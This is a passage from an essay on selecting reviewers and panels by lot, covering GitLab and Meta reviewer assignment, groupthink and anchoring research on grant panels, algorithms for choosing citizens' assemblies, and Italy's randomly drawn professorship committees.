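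The roulette's suggestion isn't binding. *Reviewer roulette via Danger*, GitLab's proposal for the automatic version, says the code's author should make the final choice of reviewer. One version of GitLab's rules makes experts in the relevant part of the code the default reviewers and uses the roulette as a fallback. Under later GitLab rules, the draw takes account of people's roles and availability, and repeating it for the same piece of work gives the same names. At least one team relies on the roulette more heavily. GitLab's *Distribution Team Merge Request Handling* tells authors to send their work directly to the reviewer it suggests.

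### Three trials at Meta

Meta, the owner of Facebook, has better evidence because it tested its changes to reviewer recommendation in randomised trials. Rigby, Rogers and colleagues (2023) report three of these trials in *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation*. Meta's engineers see a ranked list of suggested reviewers and can choose from it or name someone else.

| Trial | What Meta changed | Size | Result |
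|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2022 | Better predictions of who should review | 82,000 code changes | Accuracy up 14 percentage points, no effect on review time |
| Winter 2023 | Busy reviewers moved down the list | 28,000 authors | Mixed effect on workload, no effect on review time |
| Spring 2023 | One person picked at random when the author had named only a team | 12,500 authors | Time in review down 11.6 per cent |

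The second trial shows that it is hard to spread work through suggestions alone. Authors chose a less busy colleague who knew the code reasonably well, but when the top suggestion was someone who merely had time, they looked further down the list for someone with more experience. Elsewhere, Rigby and colleagues report that a similar system at Microsoft cut review times by 14 to 21 per cent, depending on the project, while Ericsson tried one on 47 changes, saw no benefit and dropped it.

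Only the third trial chose reviewers by lot. Meta suspected that when an author asked a whole team for a review, each member waited for someone else to do it. The new system therefore picked one of the three best-suited people at random. Reviews finished sooner, and Rigby and colleagues found no sign that reviewers were rushing.

This is good evidence for making one person responsible, but not much evidence for or against choosing that person by lot, because the trial compared naming someone at random with naming no one. Always naming the best-suited person might have been just as fast, though that person would soon have had too much to do.

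### Sharing out work is a different job from preventing favouritism

GitLab and Meta wanted to spread reviews around and get them done. In the terms of Delannoi and colleagues, this is mostly a weak use of a lottery, because these aims don't depend on the draw being blind. A rota would work better. If ten engineers share a hundred reviews by lot, the busiest will typically get about fifteen and the least busy about five, whereas a rota would give everyone ten.

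A rota is too predictable to prevent favouritism. A random suggestion doesn't prevent it either if authors may ignore it, because an engineer who wants an easy review can still pick a friend. To prevent that, the company would have to make the random pick binding, keep it unpredictable until the work is submitted, and let someone other than the author decide when a substitute is necessary. GitLab's practice of repeating the same names for the same piece of work would then be valuable, because it discourages authors from drawing again until they like the result.

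The conferences meet most of these conditions because authors never choose their reviewers. Their random matching also happened to spread the work more evenly, and at NeurIPS fewer reviewers had the maximum load or hardly any papers. But neither GitLab nor Meta reported whether random selection made reviewers stricter or led them to find more faults, so we can't tell from their experience whether it reduces favouritism in code review.

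Meta's system ranks reviewers higher if they know the author. In 2022, the time a reviewer had spent looking at the author's earlier changes influenced its rankings more than any other factor. Together with a related measure, it accounted for about 40 per cent of the model's predictive power. A promotion panel would treat such familiarity as a reason for caution, but it often helps in code review, because a reviewer who knows the author's work understands a change faster, and a colleague who approves faulty code may have to deal with the problems it causes.

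That restraint is weaker when the author and the reviewer share a deadline and someone else bears the risk. A railway could let its programmers choose their own reviewers for the timetable website and use a binding draw for changes to the signalling software. If only three people understand that software, each will still review about half of the others' changes.

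## Which causes of groupthink a draw removes

A railway that makes its random choice of reviewers binding still has to let them talk to one another, and groupthink starts in that conversation. Whether a draw makes groupthink less likely depends on what causes groupthink, and psychologists are less sure about that than the word's popularity suggests.

### Janis's conditions

Irving Janis set out the theory in his 1972 book *Victims of Groupthink*, using case histories such as the failed American-backed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in 1961. He thought cohesion was the main cause but not a sufficient one. A close-knit group got into trouble when some of the other conditions in this table were present too:

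| Condition | At the railway | What a draw changes |
|---|---|---|
| Cohesion | Members have served together for ten years and enjoy one another's company | Removes ties that come from long service |
| Insulation | The panel hears only from the supplier and the railway's own staff | Nothing, and sequestering the panel makes it worse |
| Directive leader | The chair opens by saying the design looks sound | Nothing, since someone still has to chair |
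| No set method | The panel discusses one design and never lists alternatives | Nothing |
| Similar background | Most members trained in the same method | Nothing, if most of the pool did too |
| Pressure | The old signals are failing and the board wants an answer by Friday | Nothing |

A draw reduces even cohesion only partly, because a panel from a small profession will usually include some former colleagues, and strangers can become friendly within days.

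Insulating a panel by sequestering it, as the Chinese evaluation centres do, keeps bidders away, but it also keeps out independent specialists who might know about a fault. Sequestration gives tired members a reason to agree too, so that they can go home. A railway could reduce this insulation by letting the panel telephone outside specialists on a recorded line.

### How the theory has fared in experiments

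Janis knew how each of his cases had ended before he looked for faults in the discussions, so experimenters tried to produce groupthink in the laboratory. In 1977 Matie Flowers gave small teams a crisis to solve and varied both the leader's behaviour and how well the members knew one another. Teams whose leader invited every view proposed more solutions and used more facts. Whether the members knew one another made no clear difference. In 1985 Carrie Leana also found that directive leaders reduced the number of options a group considered. But in her experiment, members of less cohesive groups held back more information than members of cohesive ones, the opposite of what Janis predicted.

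Later reviews of such experiments found fairly good evidence that directive leaders do harm and mixed evidence for the role of cohesion. Students who meet for an hour can't become as close as a committee that has met for ten years, so the experiments may have missed an effect of long service. Ramon Aldag and Sally Fuller objected more broadly that the theory was too deterministic and gave too little weight to a group's circumstances.

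The psychologist Robert Baron went further in 2005, arguing that the symptoms Janis described, such as self-censorship and pressure on dissenters, occur in many kinds of ordinary groups, even without a crisis or unusual cohesion. In his account, people conform when they identify with the group, when the discussion has made one view look like the group's norm, and when they doubt their own judgement on the matter.

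If Baron is right, groupthink can arise without the ties that form in a standing committee, so breaking one up won't necessarily prevent it. A draw could even increase members' self-doubt. A software specialist drawn for a panel reviewing track circuits will probably go along with whoever sounds most certain, and such mismatches are more common when the pool is large and mixed.

### Anchors and facts that nobody mentions

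People often use the word groupthink for any bad group decision, though such decisions have different causes. In group polarisation, for example, members who lean the same way at the start end up holding a more extreme version of that view. This can happen while everyone speaks freely, whereas groupthink involves silencing doubts.

Anchoring happens when a number someone has already seen pulls their later estimates towards it, and it doesn't require a group. *Akademiska omdömen under osäkerhet* (Roumbanis, 2015) cites an experiment in which experienced judges sentenced identical crimes. The prosecutor demanded as little as 12 months or as much as 34, which changed the sentences by up to eight months.

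A panel can also fail because its members discuss what they all know and leave out what only one of them knows. Garold Stasser and William Titus showed this in a 1985 experiment. Suppose five reviewers all know the same three good points about a signalling design. Each also knows one small fault that the others don't, and together the five faults would justify rejecting it. If the discussion keeps returning to the three shared points, the panel approves the design, even though nobody suppressed a doubt. A standing committee may do better than five strangers, because its members have already learned whom to ask about what.

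### When grant panels talk

Grant panels offer the best evidence on real experts. Reviewers usually score applications alone before they meet, so researchers can compare their scores before and after discussion.

Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017), in *'Your comments are meaner than your score'*, staged four meetings closely modelled on US National Institutes of Health (NIH) review meetings. They recruited 42 experienced reviewers and used 25 real cancer-research applications with the names changed. Three panel members read each application in advance and scored it from 1 (best) to 9. The panel then discussed the better-scoring half of its applications and scored them again.

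They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for what chance would produce:

| Scores | Agreement within a panel | Agreement between panels |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned reviewers, before discussion | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| Assigned reviewers, after discussion | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| Whole panel, after discussion | 0.67 | −0.05 |

After discussion, members of the same panel agreed much more with each other, but different panels agreed less. Among the twelve applications that at least two panels discussed, the average gap between the highest and lowest panel scores grew from 0.7 points to 1.3. The sample is small, and the change narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

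One application, under the pseudonym Molloy, shows how this can happen. Two of the panels began with the same average score, 3.0, and one stayed there. In the other, the three assigned reviewers had moved to 4 by the end of the discussion. The chair then remarked that this was "a very high score" given the concerns they had raised, and all three changed their scores to 5. Pier and colleagues counted 71 such exchanges, which they call "score calibration talk." Each panel used them to work out its own idea of what a 4 meant.

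The separate panels moved apart during discussion. They should have moved closer together if reviewers had changed their minds mainly for a good reason, such as a colleague pointing out a mistake. This matters for a draw because the panels met only once, so whatever made their members agree did not depend on years of service together.

A Finnish experiment came closer to a drawn panel because Fogelholm and colleagues randomly divided 30 reviewers between two panels. Both panels scored the same 65 health-research applications. According to *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (2026), the two panels' scores after discussion agreed no better than the simple averages of their members' earlier scores. A 2000 study of hospital care had a similar result. After discussion, paired reviewers agreed more with each other, but not with other pairs.

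Reviewers in some grant schemes agree more from the start. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, a study of European Union research grants, found high agreement among the reviewers of each proposal, usually three, both before and after they met. It suggests that the generally high quality of the proposals may partly explain this.

Discussion also moves only 10 to 13 per cent of proposals across the funding line, according to estimates cited in *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion* (Gallo, Schmaling and colleagues, 2020). The 2026 paper reports that more of these moves are downwards than upwards.

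For drawn panels, the findings extend Lever's objection about split votes to unanimous ones. If discussion produces agreement within panels but not between them, even a supplier who loses by five votes to nothing can say that another panel might have decided differently. A standing committee has an advantage because it can keep the same idea of what a score of 4 means from one meeting to the next, while each new panel has to develop its own.

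### The average on the screen

In late summer 2013, Roumbanis and two colleagues observed ten of the Swedish Research Council's nineteen panels for natural science and engineering. Three reviewers graded each application at home, mostly on a scale of 1 to 7. A computer turned the grades into a ranking, and each panel then spent two days adjusting it with everyone's grades displayed on a large screen.

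Roumbanis argues that the ranking acted as a collective anchor. Any reviewer could ask the panel to reconsider an application near the bottom, but this almost never led to a grant. One reviewer worried aloud that the panel was "sticking with our initial ranking". Three of the council's administrators complained that reviewers seemed spellbound by the numbers.

In one dispute, a reviewer graded an application 6, 6 and 6 for originality, scientific quality and the applicant's competence, while another graded it 2, 3 and 2. Neither would give way, so the chair settled it with his own grades of 4, 4 and 4. Roumbanis wonders what the panel would have decided if the chair had happened to give fives.

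Roumbanis recognised the pattern only when rereading the notes afterwards, and the study doesn't measure it. Staying close to an average of three careful readings may also be sensible, especially for someone who hasn't read the application. The administrators' complaint is still worth taking seriously, because they had no grades of their own to defend.

Drawing the Swedish reviewers by lot would have left the screen and the ranking in place. *A randomized controlled trial on anonymizing reviewers to each other* (Rastogi, Song and colleagues, 2024) summarises an experiment that suggests experts respond to such numbers even when there is no group to please. Researchers showed reviewers invented scores from fictitious colleagues, and the reviewers changed their own scores 47 per cent of the time. They lowered high scores 64 per cent of the time but raised low ones only 24 per cent. Discussion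 in the grant panels also moved more proposals down than up.

Conference reviewers' scores also converge after they see one another's scores. *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (2025) found that many reviewers changed their scores within an hour of the reviews' release. The study had no control group, so it does not show how much of the convergence came from reviewers influencing one another.

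### Does the first speaker win?

If groups follow whoever speaks first, a chair could steer a panel by choosing who opens the discussion. Earlier experiments found that the first solution anyone proposed predicted a group's decision better than the average of its members' private opinions. But the first speakers had chosen to go first, so they may have been the most forceful members, who would have swayed the group whenever they spoke.

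Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues (2020), in *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions*, separated the two explanations at ICML 2020, a large machine-learning conference. They chose 1,544 papers that seemed borderline and on which the reviewers disagreed. For 755 of them, they asked the most favourable reviewer to open the typed discussion and later asked the least favourable to join. For the other 789, they reversed the order. Because they asked both reviewers in each case, the two groups of discussions had about the same mix of people and differed mainly in the order.

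Not everyone did as asked, but the requests made a large difference to who opened the discussions. The most favourable reviewer opened 53 per cent of them in one group and 9 per cent in the other. The openers' initial scores averaged 4.03 and 2.76 respectively, on a scale of 1 to 6.

The conference accepted 21 per cent of the papers with a favourable opener and 25 per cent of the others. Herding would have produced the opposite difference, and this one could easily be chance (p = 0.12). The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 8 points lower to 1 point higher with a favourable opener, so any advantage was probably very small. The advantage could be about twice as large for the papers where the requests changed who went first, since that happened in less than half of the discussions.

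Reviewers' scores still converged by about the same amount in both groups, and the openers' scores also moved towards the average. Reviewers seem to have responded to the whole set of initial reviews, and the order of the discussion made no detectable difference.

This trial is the strongest single piece of evidence on conformity among technical reviewers, and it is reassuring. But the reviewers had all written full reviews before the discussion began, and they typed their comments over several days. A panel that meets in person without preparing has neither safeguard. The trial also doesn't show how much influence a chair has, because it randomised which reviewer went first.

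### Strangers, colleagues and rank

Leana found that members of less cohesive groups held back more, which suggests that a draw could make discussions worse. An engineer who has argued with a colleague for years knows the friendship will survive another argument, but among strangers she may judge people by their titles and keep her doubts to herself. *‘Are you siding with a personality or the grant proposal?’*, a study based on interviews with Australian grant reviewers, lists group dynamics and experience of panel membership among the themes affecting a review's fairness.

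At UAI 2022, a smaller AI conference, Rastogi and colleagues tested how hiding reviewers' names from one another affects discussion. They randomly divided the papers and reviewers into two halves. Reviewers of the same paper could see one another's names in one half but not in the other. Junior reviewers, meaning doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers, wrote an average of 0.57 comments per assigned paper when names were visible and 0.58 when they were hidden. Senior reviewers wrote 0.40 and 0.49. Visible names therefore did not noticeably reduce junior reviewers' comments, and hiding names mainly went with more comments from senior reviewers. The overall increase in comments was of borderline statistical significance.

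Across all their measures, including politeness and the influence of seniority, Rastogi and colleagues found small but significant differences in favour of hiding names. Hiding names is easy in a typed forum. A railway panel that meets around a table can't do it, but it could hold the first round of its discussion in writing.

Politeness can also suppress criticism. Gallo and colleagues surveyed 671 people who had recently served on grant panels. Most thought their discussions were fair and useful, but one described fellow members as "too polite and unwilling to offer frank opinions of weak proposals". Another said panels accepted the lead reviewer's view at face value and were reluctant to discuss a dissenting one. Only about 9 per cent of the scientists invited replied, so these answers may not be typical. They also don't show whether politeness suppresses more criticism among strangers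 or among old colleagues.

None of these studies compares groupthink in drawn and standing technical panels. Long service probably makes some committees complacent, and replacing their members would help. But the experiments provide little evidence that unfamiliarity alone makes people more candid, and the grant studies show that reviewers can reach a local consensus in a single meeting.

Shared training among the pool's members is a separate problem. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) analysed reviews from four Norwegian funders, drawing on a data set of 134,991 reviews. Reviewers of the same gender disagreed slightly less, and reviewers of more varied ages slightly more, but both effects were tiny. Specialists in an application's subject disagreed about 15 per cent more than other reviewers. A panel of experts will therefore not necessarily agree, but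 the study did not measure whether reviewers belonged to the same school of thought, the similarity that would matter most for a railway.

### What a chair can do instead

The usual remedies for groupthink apply to drawn and standing panels alike. The simplest is to have every member score the design privately before anyone speaks. A formula shows why this matters. If n reviewers are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of r, the average of their scores is as accurate as that of

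n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent reviewers. With five reviewers and no correlation, this comes to five. With a correlation of 0.5, it falls to about 1.7, and even a very large panel would never be worth more than two independent reviewers. Hesselberg and colleagues estimate that a Norwegian funder would need between 8 and 14 independent reviewers per application for the average score to reach the usual standard of good reliability. Few funders can afford to lose any of the independence they have.

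Private scoring keeps the discussion from adding to the correlation but, like a draw, it can't remove errors that the whole pool shares.

The Swedish panels also scored privately and then put the results on a screen, which may have created the anchor. A railway could circulate the written reasons first and withhold the scores until members have discussed those reasons. The final vote needs protection too. At the NIH, the assigned reviewers announce their final scores aloud. The other members then score in private, but must tell the panel if they score outside the announced range. A reviewer who doubts her own judgement can avoid telling the panel by choosing a score inside the range. If all the members wrote down their final scores before anyone announced one, there would be no announced range to influence them.

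Janis advised leaders to keep their preferences to themselves at the start, and the experiments on directive leaders support this. A common version of the rule has the chair speak last. In the Molloy case, the chair spoke last and the reviewers still changed their scores, so the chair should comment only once the scores are final. Choosing a good chair may matter more than either rule. Nearly a third of the reviewers in Gallo and colleagues' survey thought that the chair of their latest panel had not managed the discussion effectively.

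Janis also recommended assigning one member to argue against the group's preferred option. This guarantees that somebody looks for faults, but the others know that the critic may not mean it. In a 2001 experiment, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that a person who really disagreed stimulated more original thinking than someone playing the part. Since a pure lottery can't reserve a seat for a known sceptic, an organiser who draws the panel may have to assign a critic or invite a real sceptic to address the panel.

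Having reviewers rate each criterion separately can also help. In the 1990s the psychologists Hal Arkes and Robyn Dawes found that reviewers were more consistent when they did this than when they gave one overall score. According to *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research*, NIH officials reacted to this finding with intense hostility.

A more drastic remedy is to end panel discussion. Panels of six to eight astronomers used to rank proposals for observing time on ALMA, a large radio telescope in Chile. Since 2021, most applicant teams have instead had to supply a reviewer, who ranks ten other proposals alone. A computer combines the ten rankings that each proposal receives. Reviewers may read one another's anonymous comments and revise their rankings, but they changed only 6.5 per cent of them.

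*Distributed Peer Review at ALMA* (Carpenter and Corvillón, 2026) compared the two systems using more than 20,000 proposals. Overall patterns, such as which regions' proposals ranked well, stayed much the same, as did the range of topics among the top-ranked proposals. Reviewers disagreed widely about individual proposals under both systems, and the old panels' discussions had only partly reduced the disagreement. ALMA began hiding applicants' names when it switched systems, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of ending discussion. It also can't show which system chose better science.

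An observatory can average ten reviewers' rankings because it needs an order of priority. A railway deciding whether a signalling design is safe can't treat a fatal fault found by one of five reviewers as just one low score. That reviewer must explain the fault to the others, and they must listen.

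## What citizens' assemblies show, and what carries over to experts

Flanigan and Volić (2026), in *The New Mathematics of Democracy*, report that databases now list well over a thousand citizens' assemblies, citizens' juries and similar panels, with a sharp rise since 2010. An Irish assembly recommended repealing the constitutional ban on abortion, and voters repealed it in 2018. Most of these panels advise on public policy, so they only partly resemble a signalling review. But their organisers have had to deal with reluctant volunteers, overlapping quotas and one-sided briefings, and they put much of their effort into getting strangers to listen to one another. Researchers have measured some of the results.

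### From thousands of letters to one panel

Most people who receive an invitation ignore it. A comment under Equality by Lot's blog post *Putting the practice of sortition on firmer foundations* (2021) gives typical response rates of 2 to 5 per cent, which is plausible, though a blog comment is weak evidence. At those rates, the 10,000 letters that Hennig describes would bring in 200 to 500 volunteers. Six of the ten real pools that Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues studied in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens’ assemblies* (2021) were that size.

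The people who reply to invitations differ from those who don't. According to the University of Zurich, 2,004 people registered for a Swiss assembly in 2025, most of them men. A second draw corrected the gender balance, but the organisers say education is particularly hard to balance.

A Finnish experiment on immigration policy shows how people drop out at each step of recruitment. Grönlund, Herne and Setälä (2013), in *Deliberation within and across Enclaves*, sent a survey to 12,000 adults around Turku, and 4,681 answered. They left out people with moderate views on immigration and those who refused further contact, then invited the remaining 2,601 to a day of discussion, and 805 agreed. The researchers picked 366 of these volunteers, half with restrictive views and half with permissive ones, and 207 came.

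Only 86 of the 183 people with restrictive views on immigration attended, compared with 121 of the permissive ones, and those who stayed away were more strongly opposed to immigration than those who came. A quota for opponents of immigration would not have revealed this, because the milder opponents would have counted towards it. *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* (2025) proposes choosing panels likely to meet their quotas even if some members drop out, instead of relying on substitutes. This would help panels meet their quotas, but they would still lack any view that nobody in the group is willing to come and defend.

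### Making the volunteers' chances as equal as possible

A quota might require between 19 and 21 women on a panel of forty. Other quotas apply at the same time to age, region and education, and every volunteer counts towards several of them. If P is a panel of the right size, it is valid when

ℓ(g) ≤ |P ∩ g| ≤ u(g)

for every group g. The middle term is the number of panel members in the group, and ℓ(g) and u(g) are the lowest and highest numbers allowed.

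Older selection programs added one person at a time and avoided anyone who seemed likely to make a quota harder to meet later. They usually found a valid panel but gave some volunteers almost no chance of serving. Flanigan and colleagues replaced this method with a lottery over whole panels. Their program, LEXIMIN, raises the lowest selection chance among volunteers as high as the quotas allow, then does the same for the second-lowest, and so on.

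Suppose a railway needs a panel of two engineers, one from the supplier and one from outside, and one must specialise in hardware and the other in software. Six engineers volunteer: three hardware specialists and one software specialist from the supplier, and one of each from outside. Only four panels meet both requirements. The outside software specialist can sit with any of the supplier's three hardware specialists, or the outside hardware specialist can sit with the supplier's software specialist.

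Let x be the chance of drawing one of the three panels that include the outside software specialist. Each of the supplier's hardware specialists then has an x/3 chance of serving, and each of the two engineers on the fourth panel has a 1 − x chance. The lowest of these chances is as high as possible when they are equal, at x = 3/4. Five of the engineers then each have a 25 per cent chance of serving, and the outside software specialist has a 75 per cent chance.

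A real pool has far too many valid panels to list, so LEXIMIN starts with a few and computes the fairest lottery among them. It then adds the panel that would most improve the lottery, and repeats this until no other panel would help. Finally, it draws one panel from the resulting lottery.

In the ten real pools, the least favoured volunteer's chance of selection under LEXIMIN was typically about half what an equal lottery would have given. In the largest pool, 1,727 volunteers competed for 110 seats, so an equal lottery would have given everyone a 6.4 per cent chance. LEXIMIN gave everyone at least 2.6 per cent, while the older program gave at least one volunteer no more than 0.03 per cent.

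This is fairness among people who have already volunteered. *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (2020) found that when simpler programs fill quotas one person at a time, differences in who replies can still skew the representation of groups without a quota. A railway that reserves panel seats by speciality may therefore get too many engineers from firms that give their staff time off to serve.

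### Lying to get a seat

Quotas also give people a reason to misrepresent themselves. Flanigan, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Manipulation-Robust Selection of Citizens’ Assemblies*, imagine a ten-seat panel on climate policy that reserves two seats for people who are less concerned about the climate. Of 100 volunteers, only four are less concerned. If the other 96 answer honestly, each has about an 8 per cent chance of getting one of the remaining eight seats. If one of them claims to be less concerned, he competes with four others for two seats and has a 40 per cent chance. If he is selected, he takes a seat meant for someone who is less concerned.

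Organisers can't check whether volunteers state their opinions truthfully, and no selection program can remove the temptation to lie while the quotas have to correct a skewed pool. Some programs make it worse. Under LEXIMIN, a volunteer who knows which rare combination of answers the quotas need can, in the extreme case, raise his chance of selection to 100 per cent. In simulations based on eight real pools, lying still improved a volunteer's chance under a simplified version of LEXIMIN even when the researchers enlarged each pool by copying it many times. A liar didn't need to understand the program, only to give the most under-represented answer to every question. The simulations didn't measure how many real volunteers lie.

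The opposite approach, sometimes called Minimax, makes the highest chance as low as possible. This limits what a liar can gain, but it can leave honest volunteers with no chance at all. Baharav and Flanigan (2024), in *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition*, propose a compromise called Goldilocks, which in its basic form minimises

(highest chance ÷ average chance) + (average chance ÷ lowest chance)

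The three rules give the railway's six volunteers these chances:

| Rule | Each supplier hardware specialist | Outside software specialist | Each of the other two |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEXIMIN | 25% | 75% | 25% |
| Minimax | 17% | 50% | 50% |
| Goldilocks | 19% | 58% | 42% |

On seven of nine real pools, Goldilocks came within 10 per cent of both the highest achievable minimum chance of selection and the lowest achievable maximum. Organisers can also let the public check the lottery by converting it into a list of numbered panels, usually 1,000, publishing the list without names and drawing the winning number live. Volunteers can count how many of the panels they are on, which is easier than repeating the IETF's calculation.

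In *Maximally Random Sortition*, De Azevedo and Gölz (2026) object that LEXIMIN and related algorithms choose among only a few panels, so some volunteers nearly always serve together and others never do. They propose making every valid panel, meaning every panel that meets the quotas, equally likely. Drawing names at random until a panel met every quota would achieve this but take far too long, so their program uses a faster method based on counting the valid panels, which worked on 78 of 86 real selection problems. Individual chances are less equal than under LEXIMIN, but the panel as a whole is as hard to predict as the quotas allow, which matters more to a railway worried about lobbying.

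An expert pool has the advantage that the organiser can check an engineer's employer and qualifications, though not her loyalty to a school of thought. The pool's small size is a bigger problem. Suppose four of the sixty engineers specialise in cybersecurity, and the railway reserves one of its five seats for them. Each of the four has a 25 per cent chance of serving, while everyone else has about 7 per cent. A supplier that cares about that seat needs to court only four people. Each reserved seat therefore gives up some of the unpredictability that was the reason for drawing lots. In the panel of two above, the supplier could guess one of the reviewers correctly three times out of four.

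### What happens to opinions

Grönlund and colleagues tested whether the rules of a citizens' assembly would prevent group polarisation among like-minded people. They formed ten groups of people with permissive views on immigration, five groups with restrictive views and eleven mixed groups, mostly of eight people each. Every group got the same factual briefing, a trained moderator and written rules about respecting other opinions and giving reasons.

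The researchers measured opinions on a scale from 0 to 14, where 14 was the most favourable to immigration. In mixed groups, participants with restrictive views moved from 4.33 to 6.12, while those with permissive views did not change on average. In like-minded groups, restrictive participants also became more permissive, by 0.67 points, although the theory predicts that they would become more restrictive. Permissive participants in like-minded groups became slightly more permissive, as the theory predicts, but the change was barely significant.

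The result for the restrictive groups is striking, but it rests on five groups, and people in the same group influence one another. Every group had the rules, so the result can't show that they caused the change. The briefing or the moderator could have caused part of it. People chosen for their extreme answers also tend to give milder ones the next time, though the permissive groups' answers did not become milder.

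*Do discussions in like-minded groups necessarily lead to more extreme opinions?*, by other Finnish researchers, describes an experiment that introduced deliberative norms into like-minded discussions. In a related study, *Samtal om svenskan*, Lindell, Strandberg and colleagues conclude that discussion rules combined with moderation counteract polarisation in like-minded groups. This finding more directly supports facilitation, which an organiser can provide however members are chosen.

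In the largest American test, more than 500 registered voters met for a long weekend in 2019 to discuss five national issues. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, by Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, compares them with a control group of 844 people who answered the same questions but did not attend. Democrats and Republicans began far apart on 26 of 49 policy proposals. By the end they had moved closer on 22 of these, and the change was statistically significant on 19. The control group changed little. NORC's *America in One Room* reports that Democrats' positive feelings towards Republicans rose by 13 points, and Republicans' towards Democrats by 14.

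The control group makes it unlikely that that week's news caused the change. It is less clear how long the change lasted. PolicyEd's *Can Deliberative Discussions Heal Political Divides?* (2022), a set of teaching materials, includes a question for students about why the participants ultimately went back to their old views, though it also says they became more likely to take part in civil society.

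Neither the Finnish nor the American experiment isolated the effect of choosing people by lot. Neither compared randomly chosen voters with a similar mix of voters chosen by hand, who might have changed their views just as much after the same event, and neither brought 500 randomly chosen voters together without moderators and briefing papers. The results are therefore evidence for the event as a whole, and a standing committee could do most of the same things.

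An Austrian experiment separated the effect of taking part in an assembly from the effect of being the sort of person who volunteers for one. In *The Good Council*, Disslbacher, Haselmayer and colleagues (2025) compared members of an assembly on wealth inequality with volunteers who were not selected and with a sample of the population. Members learned substantially more about how wealth is distributed. A grant agency that draws its reviewers by lot could use the same design. It could ask everyone in the pool to score a few sample proposals before and after the round, then compare those who were drawn with those who were not to measure how much serving on a panel changed reviewers' standards.

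It would also need to decide which changes count as improvements. *Deliberative Distortions* (2022) distinguishes what people learn by deliberating from the effects of a group's social dynamics, such as everyone converging on the same attitude. Moving closer to the other party may be good in itself when the aim is to reduce hostility. On a signalling panel, convergence is useful only if members also become more likely to be right about the design.

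### Who sets the question and picks the witnesses

All the significant shifts in the main Finnish experiment were towards more permissive views. Grönlund and colleagues designed the briefing to be neutral, and the facts may simply have surprised people who opposed immigration. But the same team chose the subject, wrote the briefing and trained the moderators, so a sceptic could reasonably ask what would have happened if opponents of immigration had written half the briefing. The participants did have some control over the agenda, since each proposed a theme and the group then talked freely.

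The French climate convention of 2019–20 had a more ambitious task, and its organisers had more to decide. The prime minister asked 150 citizens how France could cut its greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40 per cent from 1990 levels by 2030, in a spirit of social justice. The government had already chosen the target, but the members could debate how to reach it. A governance committee planned the sessions and the programme of speakers, and a group of lawyers helped to turn the members' ideas into legal language. Both groups had a lot of influence, even if they did their jobs honestly, because members are less likely to propose a measure that no speaker has mentioned, and lawyers have to settle details that the members never discussed.

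Oregon's Citizens' Initiative Review gives organisers less to decide. As Flanigan and Volić describe it, a small panel of citizens studies a measure already on the ballot, hears from advocates and experts, and produces a statement for voters. The organisers don't write the measure, and its supporters and opponents both have good reason to find weak points in the other side's evidence. This is close to the bounded task with rival advocates that Bagg recommends.

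Shortlists deserve the same attention. In participatory budgeting, residents vote on how to spend public money, but someone must first cut a long list of proposals to the few on the ballot. Flanigan and Volić think this stage has immense power over the result, yet researchers have studied it much less than the vote. The same problem arises when a grant agency's staff reject half the applications before a drawn panel sees any.

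Technical subjects also raise the question of what lay members should do when experts disagree. *Should We Use Citizens' Assemblies to Make Health Policy?* mentions the Citizens Council of NICE, the body that advises on which treatments Britain's health service should offer. The council has dealt with questions of value, such as whether a patient's age should affect decisions, while separate committees have assessed the evidence on particular treatments. The citizens therefore don't have to decide which of two statisticians is right about a drug trial. A railway could likewise ask passengers how much delay they would accept for extra safety, and ask engineers whether the new signals provide it.

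The engineers can't avoid the disagreement over the method, but they are better placed than lay members to resolve it because they can ask for the test data. They will also often notice if the organiser has left out an important critic, which makes it harder to steer them by choosing the witnesses. However, they arrive with opinions about the method, so a balanced briefing will probably move them less than it moves people who have never thought about it.

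### What an expert panel can borrow

The Finnish moderators' way of running groups is the easiest thing to copy. They stepped in only when someone dominated the discussion, withdrew from it or was disrespectful, or when the conversation stalled. Their opening round would also suit a panel of specialists. If each of five engineers had to name one concern about a design before the open discussion, the group would at least hear about a fault that only one of them knew about.

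Recruiters can also correct some of the skew before they resort to quotas. Hennig and colleagues mention that organisers in Britain send more letters to poorer areas, and that assemblies may pay their members or offer childcare. A railway could similarly approach small consultancies first and pay for their engineers' time. Flanigan and colleagues found that a less skewed pool reduces the gains from lying, and estimate that doubling current pools would reduce those gains substantially. Assemblies can double their pools by sending more letters, but this isn't possible in a field with sixty qualified people.

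Paolo Spada and Tiago Peixoto argue in DemocracySpot's *New publication* that assemblies should stop claiming to be representative and concentrate on including people and preventing organised minorities from dominating. This advice suits a panel of five specialists, which is too small to be representative. Its organiser can still ask whether one firm or school could control it.

One-off service carries over less well to experts. A Finnish participant who changed her mind about immigration could go home and never see the group again. An engineer who has recommended a method to clients for twenty years has staked her reputation on it, and her employer and colleagues will probably hear about it if she changes her mind during a review. None of these experiments involved people with that much to lose by changing their minds. A railway can come closest to giving its reviewers the same freedom by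 letting them change their scores in private.

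## What a draw costs in expertise and reviewers' time

Reviewing technical work can take months, compared with a few weekends for serving on a citizens' assembly, and it takes engineers away from their own designs. A draw may also pass over the best reviewers. Italy's national qualification for professors, which chose its examiners by lot, provides unusually good measurements of both problems.

### How Italy filled its national committees

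From 2012, Italian researchers who wanted an associate or full professorship had to pass a national review in their discipline, the Abilitazione Scientifica Nazionale, before applying for a university's posts. *Top Researchers on Scientific Committees* (Makany and Zinovyeva, 2026) describes how the ministry chose the five examiners in each of 184 fields.

The ministry first set a minimum research output. In the sciences, it counted articles, citations and the h-index. In the social sciences and humanities, it counted articles, articles in leading journals, and books and chapters. In most fields, about half of full professors met the minimum. Roughly half of those volunteered in 2012, so a typical pool contained about a quarter of the field's full professors.

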